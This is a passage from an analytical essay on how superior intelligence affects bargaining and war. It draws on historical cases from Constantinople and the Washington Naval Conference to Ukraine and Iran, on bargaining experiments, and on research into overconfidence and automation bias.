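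In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke add that other states were less likely to attack satellite owners in major disputes, even after accounting for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They attribute this to satellites spying openly. B knows satellites are overhead and cannot easily hide from them, so A can use what it sees in negotiations without losing the source. A human spy's secret, by contrast, is often more useful in a surprise attack.

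Satellite owners differ from other states in ways that are hard to control for. Until the 1990s only the United States, the Soviet Union and China had working military reconnaissance satellites, and all three had nuclear weapons. For most of the period, the evidence on pairs in which both states owned satellites comes from three pairs, and nuclear weapons gave each of them another strong reason to avoid a major war. Japan and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons, launched their first reconnaissance satellites in 2003 and 2006, shortly before the data end.

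If satellites keep the peace by preventing surprise attacks, they should have had a larger effect after December 1976, when the United States launched its first satellite that could transmit images almost at once. Early American satellites dropped their film to earth in capsules, and in August 1968 pictures of Soviet troops massing to invade Czechoslovakia reached analysts only after the invasion.

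Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, also credits satellites with steadying relations between the superpowers. In the early 1950s the Americans knew so little about the Soviet Union that their best maps of some regions dated from tsarist times. They overestimated Soviet forces, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused, partly because his spies already had good access to the United States, so the Soviets had less to gain than the Americans from mutual transparency.

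Satellites then reversed that advantage. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and in October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his missiles. Some historians think this was one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba the next year, so exposing the bluff may have helped cause a more dangerous crisis.

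### Cannon after the fall of Constantinople

Knowledge that reaches both sides can be studied over a much longer period. Tchaouchev's working paper *Learning When to Fight* (2025), which shares its main title with the study by Gibilisco and colleagues, examines how Europeans learned what cannon could do to a fortress. By the early 1440s gunsmiths could make cannon that broke through castle walls, but commanders disagreed about how useful they were. One treatise claimed that taking a strong castle required 248 guns, roughly as many as the kingdom of France had in the 1450s.

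In 1453 an Ottoman army with up to 70 cannon breached the walls of Constantinople, which Europeans considered among the strongest on the continent. The Ottomans fired several guns at once at a single point and kept firing, so the defenders could not repair the damage. The Ottoman guns were no more advanced than those in the West.

Detailed news of the siege of Constantinople travelled slowly, and the first Greek refugees reached England only in 1455. Tchaouchev therefore uses the cost of transport from the city to estimate how early each Catholic diocese learned the lesson. He compares the number of sieges before and after 1453 in a list of 357 from Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463.

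A diocese that was closer by one standard deviation had 94 percent fewer sieges in the next five years, or about 0.9 fewer in total. Over ten years the estimated reduction was 80 percent. These figures are imprecise. The five-year estimate comes from the 73 dioceses, out of 669, that could contribute to the comparison, and its margin of error runs from a reduction of about a third to almost no sieges at all. The result holds when France and Britain are excluded, where the end of the Hundred Years' War also changed the pattern of fighting.

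Sieges became rarer near Constantinople, but wars did not. Tchaouchev suggests that once defenders knew their walls would fall, they had more reason to surrender or meet the attackers in the open, where the slow, inaccurate cannon were less useful. Agreement about what cannon could do may therefore have prevented sieges without settling the larger disputes.

The case also differs from that of A and B because attackers and defenders heard the same news. At Bamburgh Castle in northern England in 1464, the besiegers displayed their guns and threatened to execute a member of the garrison for every shot they had to fire at the walls. The garrison surrendered after the first volley. The threat was easier to believe because both sides knew what such guns could do.

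### What better-informed states knew and offered

Individual cases show more about the terms of settlements, which statistics on disputes leave out. The table lists the two episodes from the Crypto AG operation separately.

| Case | What the better-informed side knew | What it offered | What followed | Effect of the intelligence on the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22 | Japan's fallback positions | A fleet 60 percent the size of America's, with limits on Pacific bases | Japan accepted | Probably helped the United States hold firm, but this is inferred |
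| American–Japanese talks, 1941 | Japan's final proposal and its deadline | Trade in return for withdrawal from China and Indochina | War | No settlement |
| Camp David, 1978 | Egypt's messages to Cairo | American compromise drafts | Peace between Egypt and Israel | Unknown |
| Falklands, 1982 | Many of Argentina's messages | Interim United Nations administration, after the invasion | War until Argentina surrendered | No settlement before the surrender |
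| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Russia's preparations and much of its plan | Talks on missiles and military exercises | Russian invasion | No settlement |
| Iran, 2025 | The location of commanders and military sites | An American demand to end uranium enrichment | Israeli attack, then a ceasefire | Israel used the intelligence mainly to fight |

### Japan's instructions in 1921 and 1941

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing large cuts in battleships. The cuts would have left Japan with 60 percent of the American tonnage, but Japan wanted 70 percent. On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegates that they could accept 65 percent if they had to, and then 60 percent if the other powers agreed not to strengthen their bases in the Pacific. Herbert Yardley's American codebreaking bureau decrypted the cable, and Yardley published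 it in 1931 in *The American Black Chamber*.

Hughes held to 60 percent, and Japan accepted in December. Japan got the limits on Pacific bases and kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000. At 70 percent Japan would have had 367,500, so the dispute was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

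The terms were close to an offer of exactly r, the least Japan would accept. But Hughes had proposed 60 percent before Tokyo sent the cable, so at most he learned from the decrypt that he did not have to raise the figure. He might have held firm anyway, because the American public supported the cuts and Japan was struggling to pay for its fleet. The cable also showed that Japan needed something in return, and the United States gave up the right to fortify Guam and the Philippines.

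In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Yardley's book had caused an outcry in Japan by revealing how the Americans had negotiated. Japan also had other reasons to leave, including its expansion in China, so the book's effect is hard to isolate.

Twenty years after the conference, the United States had an even better source on Japan. In September 1940 army codebreakers had solved the machine cipher that Japan used for its most secret diplomatic messages. In November 1941 they read that Tokyo's next proposal would be its last and that its negotiators had until 29 November, after which, Tokyo told them, "things are automatically going to happen".

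Japan offered to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil and stopped obstructing Japan's efforts to end its war in China on its own terms. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, considered a three-month truce with limited trade but dropped the idea after China objected and Britain expressed doubts. On 26 November he asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. The fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed at about the same time, before Tokyo had read his reply.

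In 1921 the decrypts could help the United States choose among terms that both sides would accept. In 1941 there may have been no such terms, and knowing the least Japan would accept could not produce a settlement if the United States was unwilling to concede that much. Japan also expected to be weaker if it waited, as in models of preventive war, because the American oil embargo was draining its reserves.

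The decrypts also had gaps. They covered diplomatic messages, and the Japanese navy had not told the diplomats about Pearl Harbor. American leaders expected the first attack in South-East Asia. Some translations made Japan look more hostile than it was. American translators called one proposal a "revised ultimatum", though the Japanese text described something closer to final concessions. Keiichiro Komatsu argued in a 1999 book that such errors deepened American distrust. A may therefore misjudge r even when it reads B's actual instructions.

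### Crypto AG at Camp David and in the Falklands

In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, and its owners weakened many of the machines so they could read the messages. The reports drew on an internal CIA history. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed later that year that the two agencies had owned the company, and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

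According to the *Post*, the United States monitored messages between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Cairo during the Camp David talks of September 1978. Egypt and Israel reached an agreement after 13 days and signed a peace treaty the following March. The United States was the mediator, so its advantage was knowing how much Egypt could concede.

The reports do not show that the intercepts changed any of the terms. Sadat had also disclosed much of this information himself. William Quandt, an American official at the talks, wrote that early on Sadat gave Jimmy Carter a memorandum listing concessions he was prepared to make. Carter might have learned from the intercepts whether the list was complete, but that is speculation.

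Intelligence of this kind did not prevent the Falklands War. Argentina used Crypto AG machines, and the *Post* reported that the United States gave Britain intelligence on Argentina's military during the fighting. The day after Argentina invaded in April 1982, Ted Rowlands, a former Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain itself had been reading Argentine telegrams for many years.

The official British inquiry, led by Lord Franks, concluded in 1983 that the government could not have foreseen the invasion of the Falklands. Argentina's military rulers decided to invade only a few days beforehand, so earlier telegrams could not have revealed the decision. Clear evidence reached London on 31 March 1982, two days before the landings, too late to send ships or negotiate.

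In May Britain offered a mutual withdrawal and an interim United Nations administration, and Argentina refused. No published account shows whether the decrypts influenced that offer. Argentina later suspected that its machines were compromised but kept buying from Crypto AG. According to the *Post*, a company representative had persuaded it that the Americans had probably broken only an older device.

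### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

American officials used their intelligence far more openly in 2021 and 2022. The CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn that the United States knew about Russia's preparations. In December the *Washington Post* published an American estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. Washington later accused Russia of planning to stage a pretext for an invasion, and on 18 February 2022 Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

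The invasion began six days later. American officials had correctly predicted the attack, its large scale and the attempt to take Kyiv, but they had suggested it might begin on 16 February, which was about a week too early.

Other governments doubted the warnings. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would be so costly that Russia would choose other options. They were right about the cost but wrong to infer that Putin expected it. American officials read Russia's intentions correctly but thought Kyiv could fall within days. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators in March that he had misjudged Ukraine's will to fight.

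The United States was therefore good at predicting Russia's decision to invade but poor at forecasting the course of the war. It could warn Moscow that an attack would not be a surprise, but not how badly the invasion would go, and Russia itself had expected a quick victory.

In a reply to Moscow that *El País* published in February 2022, Washington offered to discuss limits on missiles in Europe and to let Russia check that two American missile-defence sites held no cruise missiles. It refused to rule out Ukrainian membership of NATO. American officials knew the size of Russia's army much better than they knew what concession, if any, would have satisfied Putin.

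A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote on Good Authority, a political science website, that the lack of surprise might make Putin hesitate. They noted that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. After the invasion, they argued in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. The invasion was a severe test of their explanation because Russia knew that everyone could see its army, although one failure does not refute a statistical tendency.

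Openness did help afterwards. Early and Gartzke say that the warnings forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans, and that satellite images may have made the international response faster and larger. These benefits help a state fight a war, or make it more damaging to the attacker, rather than help avoid it.

### Israel and Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, after two months of talks between the United States and Iran. The United States had come to demand that Iran stop enriching uranium, and Iran had refused. The two governments had planned a sixth round of talks for 15 June, and the *New York Times* reported that Iranian officials had not expected an attack before then.

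Israeli intelligence, which had failed to foresee Hamas's attack in October 2023, knew a great deal about Iran. On the first night of the June 2025 war, Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists, and agents inside the country attacked air defences and missile launchers with smuggled drones. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

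Information of this kind loses its value quickly, since commanders move and agents are caught. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas on whether spying leads to war or peace argues that Israel attacked its neighbours in 1967 partly because it had excellent intelligence on their armies. A state that fears losing such an advantage may prefer to attack while it still has it.

Israel had reasons to attack besides the intelligence, including Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium and the weakness of Iran's allies. Israel and the United States also interpreted the evidence differently. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel claimed that Iran was taking secret steps towards one.

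The ceasefire did not settle what Iran could keep. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors could not verify its location afterwards. The attack therefore made that location, one of the most important facts in any future negotiation, harder to establish.

The United States and Iran were back in negotiations when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA had learned of a meeting of senior officials in Tehran, and that the attackers adjusted their timing to coincide with it. Iran fired on Israel and on Gulf states, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April. Superior intelligence had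 let the attackers find Iran's leaders twice, but neither campaign had by then produced an agreement on enrichment.

### Paying for information in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary what each side knows, which historians cannot do with these crises. Gehrig, Levínský and Güth (2016), in *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining*, used a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses an offer receives some other payoff. This payoff plays the same role as B's expected payoff from war. The proposer does not know it but can pay to learn it.

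Responders accepted more often when they could see whether the proposer had bought the information, and the information was then worth more to proposers and to the two players combined. This supports the idea that A can gain by letting B know that it is informed. In the earlier bluffing example, that gain depended on a second offer. An ultimatum allows only one offer, so proposers may instead have changed their offers when the purchase was visible, or responders may have judged low offers differently.

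Proposers bought too much information whether or not responders could see it. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* (2003), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that players seemed to grossly overrate the information's value.

Knowledge can also hurt the player who has it. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) gave proposers a choice between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether that offer was also better for the responder. The responder always knew whether it was, but the proposer sometimes did not. The results confirmed Schelling's suggestion that ignorance can be a strength. This is probably because responders resent a harmful offer less when the proposer could not have known it was harmful.

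If A is known to see everything and offers B 0.05, it cannot plead ignorance, because B's leaders can be sure that A understood what the offer would do to them. In the experiment by Gehrig and his co-authors, by contrast, the proposer learned what the responder could get elsewhere, which helps it avoid offers too low to accept.

In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2007) let proposers see the responder's minimum acceptable offer for free. In theory, a proposer who looks should lose nearly all the money being divided, as in Poulsen and Roos's game. More proposers looked in later rounds, but many stayed uninformed, and the free information harmed proposers only slightly. Players in all these games risked small sums and had no spies to protect, so the results are better evidence about how people react when an opponent can learn their limits than about how often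 states would fight.

### Settlements that stay secret

Governments are more likely to reveal what they knew after a disaster than after a success. The attack on Pearl Harbor led to a congressional investigation that published many of the decrypts, and the Falklands war led to the Franks inquiry. A state that gets a good settlement by reading its rival's instructions to negotiators has a strong reason to keep this secret, since it may want to read them again in later negotiations. The operation using Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines, ran for decades before the public learned that the CIA and West German intelligence had owned the company.

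This can badly distort the record. Suppose states with a secret advantage enter 100 disputes, of which 80 end in a settlement and 20 in war. Historians later learn about the advantage in 15 of the wars but only 8 of the settlements. Wars would then make up 65 percent of the known cases, compared with 20 percent of all cases.

Some disputes leave no record to study because they never become crises. If B knows that A can see its weakness, it may never make a demand. A may also avoid a confrontation after learning that B is too resolute to give in.

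People who run intelligence operations like to claim successes, which biases the record somewhat in the other direction. Yardley wrote his book when he needed money, and the CIA's internal history called the Crypto AG operation "the intelligence coup of the century". Such accounts can establish that a state read its rival's messages, but they are weaker evidence that it got better terms as a result. To measure the effect at the Washington conference, a historian would have to know what Hughes would have accepted without the decrypts.

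Early and Gartzke avoid part of this problem by studying satellites. Launches are hard to hide, so researchers can list which countries had satellites in each year. Nobody outside the intelligence services could make a similar list of which states were reading whose telegrams.

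## Overconfidence in superior intelligence

A state with excellent intelligence can still cause a war if it thinks its intelligence is even better than it is. A estimates the least B will accept, then adds a safety margin that depends on how wrong it thinks the estimate could be. Suppose, as before, that A would gain S = 0.2 over fighting if B accepted an offer equal to the estimate.

In the earlier example, A knew that its estimates could be off by up to 0.1, so it added 0.05 and ran a 25 percent risk of war. Suppose new satellites and AI models then halve A's largest error to 0.05, but A thinks it has fallen to 0.02. A adds only 0.02 and expects every possible B to accept. B refuses 30 percent of the time, so war is more likely than before, even though A's estimates have improved.

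The table shows how A's opinion of its own accuracy changes the outcome when its largest error is really 0.05.

| Largest error, according to A | Safety margin | Risk of war | A's average gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | 0.114 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 30% | 0.126 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.05 | 0% | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.150 |

Too much modesty does no harm in the last row, because a state that thinks it could be off by 0.1 adds the same margin as one that knows the truth. (Extreme modesty is dangerous again. A state that thought it could be off by 0.15 would give up on covering every B and add only 0.025.)

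Experience may not correct an overconfident A. Its average gain has risen from 0.1125 before its intelligence improved to 0.126 now, so its leaders see better results. They cannot see the 0.150 they would have averaged with the right margin. A single refusal should show them that A's errors can exceed 0.02, but A has a 34 percent chance of getting through three crises without one, and when one comes, they can blame B for being irrational.

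In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated competing states and found that overconfidence could be an advantage. Overconfident states attacked more often, and their conquests outweighed their occasional failures. The simulation shows how such a bias could survive among states, but it doesn't show that any real government has benefited from it.

### Sources of false confidence

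More data can make analysts more confident without making them more accurate. In the early 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-racing handicappers to predict the results of past races, using between 5 and 40 facts about the horses. The extra facts made them steadily more confident, but on average no more accurate.

Intelligence reports also often repeat each other. If A averages 25 independent reports that are each typically off by 0.1, the average is typically off by only 0.02. If all 25 reports come from the same informant, the average is still typically off by 0.1, even though A has just as many reports.

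A may also measure its accuracy on easy questions. It can check a forecast of B's next budget within months, and might find that such forecasts are usually close. It almost never learns the least B would have accepted, so it may assume that its estimates of that minimum are equally accurate.

Physical evidence can also lead analysts to mistake a capability for an intention. In 2002, American analysts thought Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets (Friedman 2025, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*). Analysts had some evidence of this, but Friedman thinks that asking only whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made them too ready to say yes.

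Leaders can also choose the forecast that suits them. Suppose three teams independently estimate B's reservation point, each with an error of at most 0.05, and a minister who wants a hard line always uses the lowest estimate. With a margin of 0.02, the risk of war rises from 30 to 66 percent. A margin of 0.05 would still prevent war, because even the lowest estimate is off by no more than 0.05.

Advisers may tell leaders what the leaders want to hear, or what will persuade them to adopt the policy the advisers want. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, models the second case. In the model, A's leader knows everything about B but depends on an intelligence agency to learn A's own strength. The agency values victory more than the leader does.

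Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 (strong), 0.5 (middling) or zero, and war costs each side 0.1. B knows the true figure, so it will accept 0.1 of the stake if A is strong and 0.4 if A is middling. If A is middling, an agency that values victory 1.5 times as much as the leader does would get 0.65 from war and 0.60 from the settlement. It therefore reports that A is strong in both cases. If A has no chance of winning, the agency reports this truthfully because, like the leader, it does not want a war.

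The leader knows about this bias. On hearing "strong", he may think it equally likely that A is strong or middling. Offering B 0.1 is then worth 0.65 to him on average, while offering 0.4 is worth 0.60, so he offers 0.1, and B fights if A is middling. If the agency valued victory as the leader does, it could report honestly, A would make the right offer each time, and there would be no war.

Davis's leader is badly informed but not overconfident, because he discounts the report correctly. A leader who took the report at face value would expect no war. Davis also cites Tyler Jost, who argues that some ways of organising China's national security bureaucracy restricted what leaders heard and led to miscalculations.

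### Confidence among students and officials

Experiments suggest that confident people choose more aggressive policies. In *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), 130 men, mostly students, imagined that they were the American president facing a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis they chose to concede, negotiate or attack, and rated how likely their choice was to succeed. Their confidence had a modest positive correlation (0.19) with how aggressive their choices were.

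The crises were invented, so nobody could tell whose confidence was justified. People may also need to feel surer of success before they choose to attack. Johnson and colleagues doubt this explanation, but their tests of it used small groups. The correlation persisted when they controlled for political ideology, but it almost vanished among Republicans alone and among Democrats alone.

Their earlier war game is better evidence about overconfidence, because the players' predictions could turn out wrong. Players led rival countries in a dispute. Men, but not women, overestimated their chances of success, and more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

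Friedman surveyed people closer to real decisions: 1,894 officers and civilian officials, from more than forty NATO members and partners, at four military colleges. They made over 60,000 judgements about how likely statements were to be true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

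Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50 percent every time. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever possibility a question mentioned. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110 percent, when they should have totaled no more than 100. A government that asks whether B will accept an offer may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one that asks whether B will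 refuse.

In the example with two possible rivals, suppose A's officials are 90 percent sure that B is irresolute but are right only 57 percent of the time. A makes the stingy offer and expects a 10 percent risk of war, but the real risk is 43 percent. If war costs A 0.1, the stingy offer is still better. If war costs A 0.3, A should make the generous offer whenever the chance that B is resolute exceeds 36 percent, so overconfidence can cause a war that A should have avoided.

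These answers were quick intuitions, and studies of real intelligence work have found different results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. Careful analysis may therefore correct much of the bias before a report reaches a leader. But leaders in a hurry often rely on their own intuitions, and the officials Friedman studied did no better on forecasts than on questions of fact.

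### Trust in a machine's advice

Better systems may encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors from this bias with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If A's system is usually right, A's analysts may stop checking it and miss its mistakes.

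In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they thought was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

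In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, at a rate of about 45 percent. Overreliance was therefore the smaller problem in this experiment, although some participants may have trusted their own eyes.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but an exaggerated one could mislead careful users too. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

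The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Faster systems also leave less time for checking. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used its Maven system to give commanders in minutes information that once took hours or days.

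People can also do harm by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes army and navy air defence among its case studies of how operators use automation.

Language models can also overestimate their own accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found all of them overconfident. Only one did better than a forecaster who always gave the average rate at which such events occur. The models answered alone, and the study did not include the specialised systems that now match superforecasters on public questions.

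Models can forecast better when they start from a good estimate. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) asked models to predict which words companies would use in calls with investors. Their probabilities were better calibrated when the models received the market's estimate and had to evaluate it. A's system would have to estimate B's resolve without a market estimate to start from.

### Israel before 7 October 2023

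Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel watched Gaza with drones, intercepts, informants and a border fence full of sensors. It had also obtained Hamas's plan of attack more than a year earlier, the *New York Times* reported that November. The document of about 40 pages, which Israeli intelligence called Jericho Wall, described a rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot. Hamas carried out much of this plan, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

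Israeli officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had rehearsed an attack that closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginary". Soldiers who monitored the border cameras also reported unusual training near the fence, but their superiors did not act on these reports.

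Officials also believed that Hamas did not want a war. The group had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israel allowed Qatari money into Gaza and gave thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel. In terms of the bargaining model, Israel thought it was offering Hamas enough to keep the peace, with an ample margin for error.

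The Israeli army published its own inquiry in February 2025. The army had planned for a raid through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas used about 60 routes. In the hours before the attack, officers noticed several warning signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. They discussed the signs during the night and decided that an attack was not imminent.

Israel's confidence in its intelligence had also led it to collect less. According to the *New York Times*, Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. The army kept few troops on the border, partly because it expected warning of any large attack.

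### Russia before February 2022

Russia's main domestic security service, the FSB, had spied on Ukraine for decades and had informants in its government and security services. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that the FSB was so sure of a quick victory that its officers arranged housing in Kyiv before the invasion. Yet the FSB had access to polls suggesting that many Ukrainians would resist and very few would welcome Russian troops as liberators.

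Russia's military planners also assumed a quick victory. In November 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that Russia had planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Riot police, who are of little use against an army, were among the first units to advance on Kyiv.

Few people could have corrected Russia's plan to invade Ukraine. To preserve surprise, Russia kept it from most of its officers until shortly before the invasion, so those who knew the state of their units could not object. Senior officials had reason to keep quiet. Three days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin humiliated Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service, on television when Naryshkin gave a hesitant answer about recognising the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine.

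American officials said in March 2022 that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. The officials had an interest in portraying him as isolated, and their claim was about what he was told after the invasion, not before it. It is also unclear whether the FSB misled Putin or gave him evidence to support a decision he had already made.

Russia misjudged how the war would go and so overestimated its payoff from fighting. This differs from the mistake in the safety-margin example, which is to offer slightly less than the other side would accept.

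### Whether the intelligence was to blame

Both cases can be explained without blaming an intelligence advantage. In Israel, the July analyst had much the same information as the colonel and judged it better, so the failure was in how the army treated her warning. In Russia, secrecy and fear of the leader kept bad news from the top. A different commander or a less frightened cabinet might have used the same intelligence well.

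States with poor intelligence can be overconfident too. In 1904 Russia knew far less about Japan than Japan knew about Russia, but still thought its own victory was almost certain. The officials Friedman studied were overconfident about questions on which they had no special information.

Fear of the leader does not fully explain the Russian case, however, because American analysts also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Russia acted on a widespread assumption. Its intelligence advantage was also doubtful by then, since Ukraine was receiving American warnings. The case is mainly an example of a state that believed it understood its neighbour.

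The Israeli case is stronger evidence that an intelligence advantage can itself do harm. Good intelligence made it seem unnecessary to keep more troops on the border or to keep listening to the radios. Israel would have needed more troops there if it had expected no warning of an attack, and it would have had more reason to keep listening if it had doubted its understanding of Hamas.

Neither case shows how often this happens, because both are famous for going wrong. The study of reconnaissance satellites found fewer serious disputes among states that could see their rivals' forces, which suggests that overconfidence does not usually cancel the benefits of better information.

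### Remedies

Governments often use red teams, groups assigned to challenge the prevailing view, but the evidence for them is mixed. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments, which still existed in 2023. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought better when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. Israel had a sincere dissenter in July 2023, but she lacked the authority to change the army's plans.

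Davis's model implies that a red team would also need to lack the agency's preference for war. Otherwise, it would have the same reason to exaggerate A's strength.

The evidence that training reduces overconfidence is more direct. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read it (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. But the officials who read it still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time, and Friedman did not test whether the effect lasted.

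Training may also partly explain the West Point cadets' better judgement, but students were not randomly assigned to West Point. The training does not seem to have made the cadets better at accepting correct advice.

Analysts can state how far off their estimates might be. In experiments published in 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security officials who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. In the safety-margin example, stating the correct error range of 0.05 would eliminate the risk of war, but stating a range of 0.02 would leave the risk at 30 percent and might make the leaders feel safer.

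A can check whether some of its estimates are consistent before any outcome is known. If its system gives a 70 percent chance that B will accept an offer and a 40 percent chance that B will refuse it, at least one figure is wrong, because the two should add up to 100 percent. Someone who bet at such odds could lose money whatever B did. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, the term used in the title of *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). However, a system's estimates can be consistent and still be wrong about B.

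A can find the true range of its errors by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Suppose A also estimates B's limits in smaller disputes, such as trade talks, and later learns what they were. If A's largest error is actually 0.05, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of five estimates will be off by more than 0.02. If A learns only whether B accepted each offer, and each offer included A's usual margin of 0.02, there is still an 83 percent chance that B will refuse at least one. If B bargains over trade much as it would over territory, A can discover its error through a failed trade deal, which does much less harm than a war.
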